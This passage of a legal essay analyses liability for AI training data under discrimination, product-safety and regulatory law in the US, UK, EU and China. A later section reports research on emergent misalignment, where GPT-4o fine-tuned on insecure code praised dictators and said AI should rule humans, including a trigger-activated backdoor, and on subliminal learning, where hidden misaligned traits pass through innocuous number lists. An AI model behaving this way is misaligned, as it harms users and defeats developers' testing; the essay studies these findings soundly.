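Kim goes furthest in arguing that a finished model may sometimes use race lawfully. For instance, unstable housing might predict reoffending less well for Black defendants than for white ones, and a model that took race into account could adjust for this and be more accurate for both groups. But *Manhart* is a serious obstacle to the same approach in employment, because the city's pension plan in that case was unlawful even though it relied on accurate generalizations about women.

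### After the 2023 admissions ruling

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had unlawfully considered race in admissions. The Court reasoned that places are limited, so an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others. Jobs are limited too, so opponents of rebalancing will use that reasoning against Kim's claim that removing bias takes nothing from anyone.

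The ruling concerned universities and did not overrule *Weber*, but it makes affirmative action a less dependable defense. This weakens Bent's approach more than Kim's, and it gives developers a stronger reason to show that their corrections never classified applicants by race.

Some later decisions support the distinction Kim draws. In December 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a Boston plan that distributed places at selective public schools by grades and zip code, even though officials had wanted more racial diversity. A year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. But in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court unanimously held that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof under Title VII. Firms are likely to face more suits from people who believe they lost a job because of a correction.

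### Federal pressure against correcting bias

President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* told agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Its examples of bias include manipulating how models represent race or sex. The order covers federal purchasing, so a private employer can still buy a résumé screener trained on rebalanced data. But a company that sells the same model to everyone may curate its data to keep government customers.

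Another order, in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Colorado's 2024 law, an early target, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the law would force it to change its training data (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*).

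The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities violates the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional rule against discrimination by governments. It also objected to the law's exemption for some uses of AI meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The exemption covered expanding a pool of applicants or customers, which is close to what the employer did in *Duffy*.

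No court decided whether the department was right. LawFuel reports that a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at both sides' request, and Colorado replaced the law on 14 May. The new version takes effect in January 2027 and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests this may leave the court with little or nothing to decide.

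The Federal Trade Commission then tried a different theory. In July 2026, it proposed a policy statement saying that developers probably deceive consumers when they steer a model toward goals that users don't expect (Fentonmiller, 2026, *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*). Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that this includes steering to comply with state laws. The proposal names Colorado's law, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

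Even a final policy statement does not create a new offense. The commission would still have to prove in a particular case that a developer misled consumers about something important to them. A firm that tells employers how it rebalanced its data has a good answer to that charge. It is also doubtful that a screener should be called "accurate" if it only predicts correctly what past managers would have decided. Fentonmiller adds that the First Amendment may protect a developer's choices about what its model outputs. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object to the government acting as an arbiter of truth.

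For a private employer, Title VII therefore remains the main legal limit on correcting a dataset. But if courts accepted the Justice Department's theory that the Constitution forbids governments to impose disparate impact liability, an employer would have less legal reason to correct the data.

### Direct discrimination without intent

In British and EU law, the counterpart of disparate treatment is direct discrimination, which does not require an intention to discriminate. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a married couple, both 61, went to a public swimming pool that was free for people of state pension age. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mrs James swam free and Mr James paid. The council meant to help pensioners, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found direct discrimination because Mr James would have swum free if he had been a woman.

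Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that lawyers have been too quick to treat all algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. According to slides by Kelly-Lyth, a claimant can establish direct discrimination in British law by showing either that the criterion itself is discriminatory, as the pension age was, or that a protected trait influenced the decision-maker's reasoning, perhaps unconsciously.

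The screener's penalty for attending a women's college could well be direct discrimination, because it affects only women. In *Dekker* (1990), the European Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be pregnant. However, most women never attended a women's college, and British judges have sometimes wanted an exact match between the criterion and the protected trait. A penalty for gaps in employment would have to be challenged as indirect discrimination, because men have gaps too.

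The classification matters because employers can justify indirect discrimination but generally not direct discrimination (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, 2024). An employer could not defend the college penalty by proving that it helped predict performance.

*Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Campbell and Smith, 2022) gives a narrower account, which requires the decision-maker to regard the protected trait as a reason for treating someone badly. An employer that did not know about the penalty would not meet this requirement, and it is hard to say that a model regards anything as a reason. The account fits ordinary ideas of blame better, but it is hard to reconcile with Mr James winning his case.

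If good intentions are no defense, they don't protect an employer that favors women either. In Britain, lowering the screener's passing score for women would normally be direct discrimination against men. The Equality Act 2010 lets an employer prefer a candidate from an underrepresented group when two candidates are equally qualified, but not routinely. An employer can more safely find better records of women's work or replace the label "hired", provided data protection law lets it use the data on applicants' sex needed to check the result.

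## Laws that set duties for datasets in advance

A lawsuit over a dataset usually begins after a model has injured or rejected someone. Regulators can act earlier by telling developers how to choose and check their data before a product goes on sale, or by requiring buyers to ask about the data. Most of these rules apply even if nobody can prove that a dataset harmed a particular person.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

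The EU's AI Act works much like the safety rules for lifts and medical devices, which makers must meet before selling a product. Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the text as amended in July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 10*), developers need "data governance and management practices" that suit the system's purpose and cover eight subjects. The first is "the relevant design choices", and the others include the data's origin, labeling, cleaning, possible biases and gaps, and the assumptions behind it.

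That phrase is weak evidence that curation counts as design under European law, though a plaintiff might quote it for that purpose. The list has one entry for design choices and separate entries for data collection and labeling, and it doesn't specify what the developer is designing. It is meant as a guide to what developers should manage, so it would be of little help to a court deciding what kind of defect a product has.

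The entry on assumptions is more useful. It makes developers consider what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The résumé screener fails here because its developer treats "hired" as a measure of ability. Article 10 would require the developer to examine that assumption before selling the screener, whereas in an American disparate impact case the rejected applicant has to raise the problem afterwards. Article 10 also singles out biases that arise when a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as would happen if the employer retrained the screener on people the screener had selected.

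The datasets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also suit the people and places the system will serve. A mole app trained mainly on pale skin would probably fail this test wherever many patients have dark skin. The version with the misaligned spreadsheet is harder to judge because, despite its 2,000 wrong labels, a firm that had checked its labels sensibly could argue that it had done its best. The Commission's summary of Article 10 omits "to the best extent possible" from the requirement that datasets be "free of errors", but the summary has no legal force.

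### Which systems, and when

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, or if it is part of a product that already needs an independent safety check, as many medical devices do. Article 10 was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the deadline is now 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms the move to 2027 and 2028. The Commission had wanted a conditional timetable, but A&O Shearman reported during the negotiations that Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates.

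Article 10 will therefore apply to the résumé screener from December 2027 and to the mole app, which is probably a medical device, from August 2028. It will probably never apply to the companion chatbot, because companionship is not a listed use. Companies that make general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they trained on, but a developer could train on a forum full of self-harm threads, disclose it, and still comply.

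Under Article 111, the rules apply to systems outside the public sector that are already on the market at the deadline only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This raises the question of whether data is part of a system's design. If the screener's developer keeps its code and retrains on new applications in 2028, it will want to argue that the design hasn't changed. A regulator can reply that new data may change who gets an interview as much as new code would. The Act's recitals support the regulator's position, because they equate a significant change with an unplanned modification that affects compliance, and Article 10 makes the choice of data a matter of compliance.

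### Sensitive data for finding bias

To learn whether the mole app misses more cancers in some ethnic groups, its developer needs to know which group each photograph comes from. EU data protection law generally prohibits using data on ethnic origin or health without a special justification. The original AI Act provided one in Article 10(5), which *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyzes. The Omnibus replaced that paragraph with a broader rule in a new Article 4a.

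artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* allows developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The developer must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job. It must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. Deployers, and developers of every other kind of AI system or model, may use sensitive data on the same conditions, though Article 4a does not oblige them to look for bias. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Commission had proposed a simple test of necessity, but the legislators restored the strict one.

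Sex is not a sensitive category under data protection law, so the screener's developer can compare men's and women's scores without relying on Article 4a, although the ordinary data protection rules still apply. For ethnic bias, two of Article 4a's conditions may make a later lawsuit harder. The ban on sharing the data makes it difficult to hire an outside auditor, and because the developer must delete the data, a claimant who sues three years later may find the developer's written reasons but no data to retest.

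### China's separate stages

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to take effective measures against discrimination when they design algorithms, select training data, generate and optimize models, and provide services. The Interim Measures apply to services that generate content for the public in mainland China, so they would cover the companion chatbot, which the EU's Article 10 leaves out, but probably not a screener that only scores applicants for an employer.

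Naming data selection separately from algorithm design has little direct legal consequence, because the same duty applies at every stage and the penalties do not depend on which stage went wrong. It does prevent a provider that did nothing about its data from defending itself by saying that its algorithm was neutral. The separate naming does not imply that data selection falls outside a product's design in Chinese liability law. The Civil Code makes producers liable for defective products without dividing defects into design and manufacturing. If a court accepted that a chatbot was a product, the plaintiff would not need to show that its data was part of its design.

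The separate mention matters more in practice because it comes with more specific rules about data. Articles 7 and 8 require lawful sources, efforts to make the data more accurate and diverse, clear instructions for labelers, and spot checks of their work. Under guidance that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, a developer should reject a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. Reviewers should then check at least 4,000 random items from the whole dataset, and at least 96% should pass.

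This sets something like an engineering tolerance for a dataset, which Article 10 never does. A large dataset can meet it and still contain a lot of unacceptable material. If the 9.7 billion web pages left after the Olmo 3 team removed duplicates only just met the 96% rate, almost 390 million of them would be unacceptable. The guidance also counts government-banned political content as unacceptable, so the pass rate is partly a measure of censorship.

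### The police force that never checked

A British court has applied a duty about training data to the buyer of a system. In 2017 South Wales Police began a trial of software that compared faces in crowds with a watchlist. Edward Bridges challenged two uses of the software in Cardiff. He relied partly on the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

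Bridges argued that the police had never tried to find out whether the software was biased, but he did not claim that it was. The lower court saw "an air of unreality" in this argument because nobody had produced firm evidence of bias. The Court of Appeal thought that reasoning was backwards. *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) explains that the duty exists so that public bodies do not inadvertently overlook such information, and that they may have to obtain it if they lack it.

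Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, said that an imbalance in the faces used for training could make the software less accurate for some groups. To rule this out, someone would at least need to know how many men, women and people of different races were in the dataset. An employee of the software's maker, NEC, replied that it contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that its exact makeup was commercially sensitive. The judges considered the secrecy understandable but held that it did not enable the police to meet their duty, which they could not delegate.

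The police also relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, 208 of them false. He saw no bias because 98.5% of the people in the false alerts were white. That figure is little evidence either way without the racial makeup of everyone scanned, and the police had deleted the data on people who did not trigger an alert. If the cameras had scanned 100,000 white people and 500 others, for example, the 205 false alerts for white people and three for others would mean that the software wrongly flagged the others about three times as often as white people.

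The officers' review of each match before stopping anyone was not enough either, because people also make mistakes when identifying faces. The court declared that the police had breached the duty, but it did not find that the software was biased or rule on NEC's conduct. The government had to test the algorithm in this case, and *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) treats the case as guidance on whether the government or the affected person should have to do so.

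The decision puts indirect pressure on developers, because a police force that cannot learn enough about a system's data, or arrange independent tests of the system, has a legal reason to buy a different one. But the equality duty applies only to public bodies and others carrying out public functions, so a city council that bought the résumé screener would have to investigate it, but a supermarket would not.

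### Colorado and California

Colorado's new law requires much less of developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the law will cover automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, starting on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), developers must describe to deployers the categories of data they used for training, "to the extent known". They must also disclose known limitations and keep records for three years. The law does not require the data to be representative or accurate.

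The résumé screener's developer might satisfy Colorado's disclosure duty by describing its training data as "past applications and hiring outcomes". An alert employer could learn a good deal from that, but "historical employment data" might also comply, and the employer would learn almost nothing from it. A firm that builds on another company's model can also truthfully say that it doesn't know what data the model was trained on. In Colorado, not knowing limits what the developer has to disclose, although in *Bridges* it was the breach.

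If the tool contributed to the applicant's rejection, she gets a notice within 30 days. She can then ask for the types and sources of personal data used, to the extent the developer has disclosed them to the employer. The rules exempt most medical devices, as well as general chatbots whose developers neither market them for important decisions nor permit that use.

California has a broader disclosure law and a more demanding rule for employers. Since 1 January 2026, Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets. xAI is challenging the law on constitutional grounds. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, whether it includes personal information, and what cleaning the developer did and why. The law does not require developers to test for bias. But a developer that filtered out self-harm threads could say so in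 its summary, and if a summary mentions no such filtering, a plaintiff might point to the omission.

The employment rule, from California's Civil Rights Council, took effect in October 2025. Employers must keep data from automated hiring tools for four years, including data used to customize a tool for a particular employer. The ten years of applications used to train the invented screener fit that description. The rule also makes evidence that an employer did or did not test for bias relevant to a discrimination claim or defense. A court can consider how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results.

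### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has sometimes made companies destroy models because of the data used to build them. This remedy, called "algorithm disgorgement", is for products built on data that a company should not have used (CyberScoop, *Forcing companies to delete their algorithms*). According to Mintz (2024), the FTC first ordered it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested data from Facebook users. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, agreed to delete within 90 days any models developed "in whole or in part" with improperly obtained data.

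The words "in part" make this remedy severe, because it can apply to a whole model even if only a small share of the forbidden photographs went into training it. The FTC does not have to show that the photographs changed how the model behaves, whereas a plaintiff in a product liability case must connect the data to an injury. For a large language model, complying could mean repeating a training run that cost many millions of dollars.

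The remedy originally depended on how a company had obtained its data, not on the data's quality. In that form, it would not help the applicant rejected by the screener, because the employer was entitled to keep its old applications. But *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how the remedy's scope has since expanded significantly. In December 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards against false matches, which were more common in Black and Asian neighborhoods. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any models derived from them.

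The FTC now seems reluctant to order deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador calling such deletions "more extreme measures", though he added that every option remained available. On the day he spoke, in March 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photographs to the facial recognition company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement did not require any deletion.

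Clarifai deleted the OkCupid photos anyway. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the company certified the deletion to the FTC in April and told a member of Congress that it had also destroyed the models trained on the photos. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. It is unclear whether other companies still use models derived from the photos.

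The FTC still restricts what companies can do with data. Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026) reports that in June the agency ordered an education company to delete data it did not need. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which a judge signed the same month, gives the data broker Kochava 90 days to make old location records anonymous or non-sensitive unless it can show that people consented, but does not mention models. *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement* (2026), written by former FTC officials in the Yale Journal on Regulation, criticizes the order for restricting the sale of sensitive location data but not the company's own use of it. Kochava could presumably still train models on such data if it kept the results to itself.

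### Using these rules in a private suit

None of these laws provides damages to people harmed by a dataset. Regulators enforce the AI Act and can fine a developer that breaks Article 10 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce that state's disclosure rules, and until 2030 the office must generally give companies 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. But the laws can produce evidence for a private claim.

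Most of that evidence consists of documents that a cautious firm might otherwise never write. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the developer to examine the data for possible biases and identify gaps. The Act also requires the developer to keep, for ten years, technical documentation on where the training data came from and how it was selected, labeled and cleaned. An American plaintiff injured by the same product could ask for those files in discovery.

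Breaking a rule can itself be evidence. The *Bridges* judgment quotes a British law on surveillance cameras under which a court can take into account a failure to follow the official code, although the failure does not by itself make anyone liable. In the United States, a breach may amount to negligence per se. Under Europe's new product liability directive, breaking a mandatory safety requirement can create a presumption that the product was defective. Article 10 starts to apply to medical devices in August 2028, so the family of the mole app's user could hardly base that presumption on it before then.

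A Chinese court has used the 2023 measures to judge whether a company took reasonable care. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found an AI company liable for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, partly because the company lacked the complaints channel and image labels that the measures require. The court refused to order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the company was using a model that another firm had trained.

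Complying with these laws helps a developer less than breaching them helps a plaintiff. The Colorado law provides that compliance is no defense to violating any other law, and it expressly preserves product liability and discrimination claims. Under a separate Colorado statute, a product is presumed not to be defective if it met the applicable government standards when sold. But a plaintiff can rebut that presumption, and a rule about describing data is hardly a standard for product safety.

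Even a developer that complies with Article 10, which does set standards for the data, could be liable. Those standards depend on the system's intended purpose, while product liability also covers foreseeable uses that the maker did not intend. If the mole firm designed its app for adults and trained it on representative photographs of adults, it might satisfy Article 10. It could still be liable if a parent used the app on a child, because that use is foreseeable.

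The duty in *Bridges* is easier to satisfy completely, because it concerns process, not outcome. A police force that tested its software thoroughly and considered the results with an open mind would meet the equality duty. But someone the software wrongly flagged could still sue for indirect discrimination if it made more mistakes about people of their race, and the force would then have to justify using it.

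## Foreseeing and proving the cause of behaviour that no one chose

A developer can comply with every rule about datasets and still be surprised by how its model behaves. If that behavior injures someone, the developer will probably say that nobody could have foreseen it. This might mean that the developer did not intend the behavior, could not have predicted its exact form, or could not have foreseen harm of that kind. In most injury cases, only the last is a good defense.

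### What a developer has to foresee

| Claim | Developer did not intend the behavior | Developer could not predict its exact form | Developer could not foresee that kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | No defense | No defense | Usually a defense |
| Design defect | No defense | No defense | Usually a defense |
| Manufacturing defect | No defense | No defense | Rarely a defense |
| Disparate treatment | Usually a defense | Little relevance | Little relevance |
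| Disparate impact | No defense | No defense | No defense |

The firm behind the companion chatbot trained the model on the self-harm threads, and anyone could foresee that the model might imitate them. That is true even though the firm wanted no teenager to be hurt and no engineer could have predicted the exact replies. Even SB3502, the Illinois bill that counts unexpected behaviour as part of a design, would require proof that the developer knew or should have known of the danger. The employer with the résumé screener cannot defend itself against a disparate-impact claim by showing that the result surprised it.

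Two British cases show why courts usually ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, the vapor exploded, and he was badly burned. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but it was obvious that a child might burn himself on a lamp, so the House of Lords allowed his claim. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of molten liquid. The heat changed the cover chemically, which nobody then knew could happen, and shortly afterwards the vat erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal rejected the man's claim, although a splash would have been foreseeable.

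Requiring people to foresee the exact accident would excuse almost everyone, since most accidents are odd in their details. It would also be unnecessary, because workmen can guard a lamp without knowing how a child will knock it over. But if any foreseeable harm were enough, people would be liable for dangers that no sensible precaution of theirs was meant to prevent. American courts mostly take a similar middle course. Under *McCain*, the Florida decision that the judge in *Garcia* relied on, the precise way the injury happened does not matter.

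Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly it is described, and it is hard to decide how broad the description should be. The same event can be described as "dangerous advice from a chatbot", which was foreseeable years ago, or as "advice to commit crimes, from a model fine-tuned only on computer code", which was not.

### Insecure code and advice to commit crimes

Jan Betley and colleagues produced that event in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about violence or politics. When asked about unrelated subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes generated answers praising dictators, recommending crimes or stating that AI should rule over humans.

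The team picked eight questions for their interesting answers, and about 20% of the replies to them were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways the model's developers would reject. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how common the problem was, though a product that gave one such answer in seventeen would still be alarming.

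Models that the team fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the broad misalignment also largely disappeared when the training examples contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it for a security course. A reviewer who read only the code could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. The model was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so ordinary testing before release would have missed the problem.

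Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment in 2026 on GPT-4o and 12 models whose parameters are public, scoring more than a million replies. They asked the models to complete neutral sentences, such as one about what they would do to somebody who betrayed them. After training on secure code, one model wrote that it would "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, it wrote that it would track the person down with a gun. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only 2 of the 12 other models did so consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three more became misaligned in one of two training runs.

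Models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs that became broadly misaligned, stopping training earlier would have avoided this while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. The researchers conclude that the misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* attributes this to a pattern of internal activity, something like a bad character, that the model already had before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy,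 Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes another account, in which it is easier for training to make a model bad in general than bad only at code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open, because each explanation rests on different models and data. It also reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things. If these tendencies hold, a developer may be able to foresee roughly what kind of harm a dataset will cause.

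### Traits carried by lists of numbers

Someone who read the training data in emergent misalignment would find bad code, but *Subliminal Learning*, by Alex Cloud and colleagues, reports a case in which a reader would apparently find nothing wrong. The paper first appeared in July 2025 and came out in *Nature* in April 2026.

The researchers gave a "teacher" model some trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. They had it continue lists of random numbers, removed anything that was not a number, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. When they asked for its favorite animal, the student's answer was the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers deleted numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Neither people nor AI classifiers could find the trait in the lists.

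The team also proved a limited mathematical result. If the teacher and student start from the same parameters and the teacher then moves slightly away from them, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student in the opposite direction, whatever the outputs are about. This fits the finding that the trait did not pass between models that started from different parameters.

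Later studies have extended and limited the finding. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates the effect on seven new tasks, and *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which traits survived paraphrasing of the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that a trait can pass between different models if the data covers enough subjects. But *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as apparently brittle.

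*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a trait can work like a constant push on a model's internal activity, which leaves slight statistical traces in everything the model writes. A student model of the same kind learns the push from these traces, but a different model would not respond to them in the same way. This explanation does not cover every case, and a small Google model picked up traits much less readily than another model tested.

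### Looking back with the right spectacles

Both discoveries help developers who trained their models earlier. Before publishing, Betley's team showed other researchers a long list of real and invented results, and they found the real ones highly surprising. A developer whose coding assistant behaved this way in 2024 could hardly have been expected to know more than those researchers.

In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), a spinal anesthetic left two patients at an English hospital paralyzed. The hospital had kept the sealed glass ampoules of anesthetic in disinfectant, which seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The Court of Appeal found no negligence, because the operations took place in 1947, four years before the first textbook warning. Lord Justice Denning wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." But he added that a hospital that carried on the same way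 after the warning would be negligent.

The papers on emergent misalignment and subliminal learning are warnings of that kind. A developer that fine-tunes a large model on flawed code in late 2026 should know that the damage may spread to other subjects. It should test the model on those subjects and save copies during training so that it can return to an earlier one. A developer that trains on another model's outputs should know that checking the outputs by reading them is not enough. It can record which model produced them and test that model for bad traits, particularly if the two models started from the same parameters.

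Some of these precautions take little time or computing power. Reddy and colleagues rank training examples by how closely they push a model in the same direction as unsafe answers do. Ranking 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight high-end chips. The examples they removed included stories containing arithmetic and records of failed software commands, which no filter for harmful content would have caught. A precaution with so small a burden will often satisfy the Hand formula even when the risk is small.

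Developers can reply that the published results predict little about any particular model. Someone who fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on code can cite Schreiber and Goldstein, who saw no consistent effect below 200 billion parameters. This argument is reasonable for code but risky for other data. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite an earlier study in which a 32-billion-parameter model showed no misalignment after training on insecure code, but about 42% after training on medical data.

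Developers may also object that foreseeability would no longer limit liability if a paper's finding that narrow data can cause broad harm made every later harm foreseeable. They have a point, but the plaintiff must still identify a precaution that the developer should have taken and show that it would have helped. A firm that tested its model thoroughly and missed a hidden trigger has a good defense to negligence, even if everybody in the field knew that such triggers were possible.

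Under Europe's new product liability directive, a manufacturer has a defense if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. This test is stricter than asking what a reasonable firm knew. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that the test under the earlier directive covers the most advanced knowledge, provided it was accessible. A paper that is free to read online surely counts as accessible. The manufacturer must also consider knowledge that appears after the sale while the product is still under its control, so a firm that keeps updating a chatbot cannot rely for long on the defect having been undiscoverable at launch.

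### Whether different data would have prevented the harm

Even if the harm was foreseeable, the plaintiff must prove what caused it. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened if the defendant had acted properly. In a claim about a dataset, the plaintiff can try to prove this with the same comparison between two models that shows a safer dataset was available.

Suppose the companion chatbot encourages self-harm in 8 of every 1,000 test conversations with distressed users, and a version trained on filtered data does so in 3. If $r_1$ is the rate for the model on sale and $r_0$ the rate for the alternative, the chance that the data made the difference in a particular case is roughly

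$$\frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1} = \frac{8 - 3}{8} = 62.5\%$$

A plaintiff in a civil case has to show that causation is more likely than not, so a 62.5% probability is enough. If the filtered version had encouraged self-harm in 5 conversations per 1,000, the probability would be 37.5%, and the claim might fail even though the filter would have prevented many injuries. Some American courts apply this reasoning in drug and chemical cases, looking for evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk.

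The invented teenager talked to the chatbot for months, which makes causation harder to prove. If each conversation is independent of the others, the model on sale has about an 80% chance of encouraging self-harm at least once over 200 conversations, and the filtered version has about a 45% chance. The formula now gives only 43%, even though the two models are the same as before. This calculation assumes that a single bad reply is enough to cause the injury. If the harm came from many such replies, the plaintiff's case would improve, because the filtered version would have produced fewer of them.

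Stored conversations are better evidence than averages. An expert could give both models the teenager's actual conversation up to the harmful reply, have each answer it 1,000 times, and count the harmful replies. The defense would object that the teenager would have had a different conversation with the other model from the start.

The user's prompt, the firm's written instructions to the model and any later training also contribute to the model's behaviour. This complicates the evidence more than the law, because an injury can have several causes and the plaintiff needs to prove only that the defendant's conduct was one of them. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the insecure code caused misalignment only when training continued long enough. A developer could not escape liability by blaming the length of training, because it chose that too. It would have a stronger argument that something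 else caused the harm if another party fine-tuned the model afterwards, or if the user spent an hour prompting it to give a forbidden answer. When the model has been fine-tuned, the expert has to test the earlier version, which the developer may not have kept.

### Tracing a reply to its sources

Data attribution offers a different kind of evidence. These methods score each training example by its contribution to a particular reply. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes the ideal method as removing the example, retraining the model and seeing what changes. Nobody can do that for billions of examples, so researchers estimate the result. A common estimate is the influence function:

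$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training example and $z'$ is the reply. The term $\nabla L(z)$ describes how training on the example would change the model's parameters, and $\nabla L(z')$ does the same for the reply. $H$ corrects for how sensitive the model is to different changes. A high score means training on the example also makes the reply more likely.

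Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues checked such estimates against real retraining in *Under the Influence* (2026). They trained small models with and without all the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact, and tested whether the methods could find those sentences. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences showed that pattern. For facts, the best result was 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, mentioned only half of it, for example only Paris.

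The full Wikipedia model gave the right answer for about 660 of the facts that its data supported, and the model retrained without the supporting sentences still gave the right answer for about 400 of them. The filter may have missed some sentences, or the model may have inferred the answers from related text. Either way, a plaintiff who proves that the chatbot learned to encourage self-harm from a forum thread may not have proved that it would have behaved better without that thread.

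The answer also depends on which attribution method is used. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models. Methods of the same type often agreed about which of two training examples mattered more, but methods of different types mostly agreed little more often than chance. They warn that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. American federal judges must check that an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the testimony, and they consider whether anyone has tested the method and how often it goes wrong. Given these results, a judge could reasonably exclude an expert who used a single attribution method to blame a single document.

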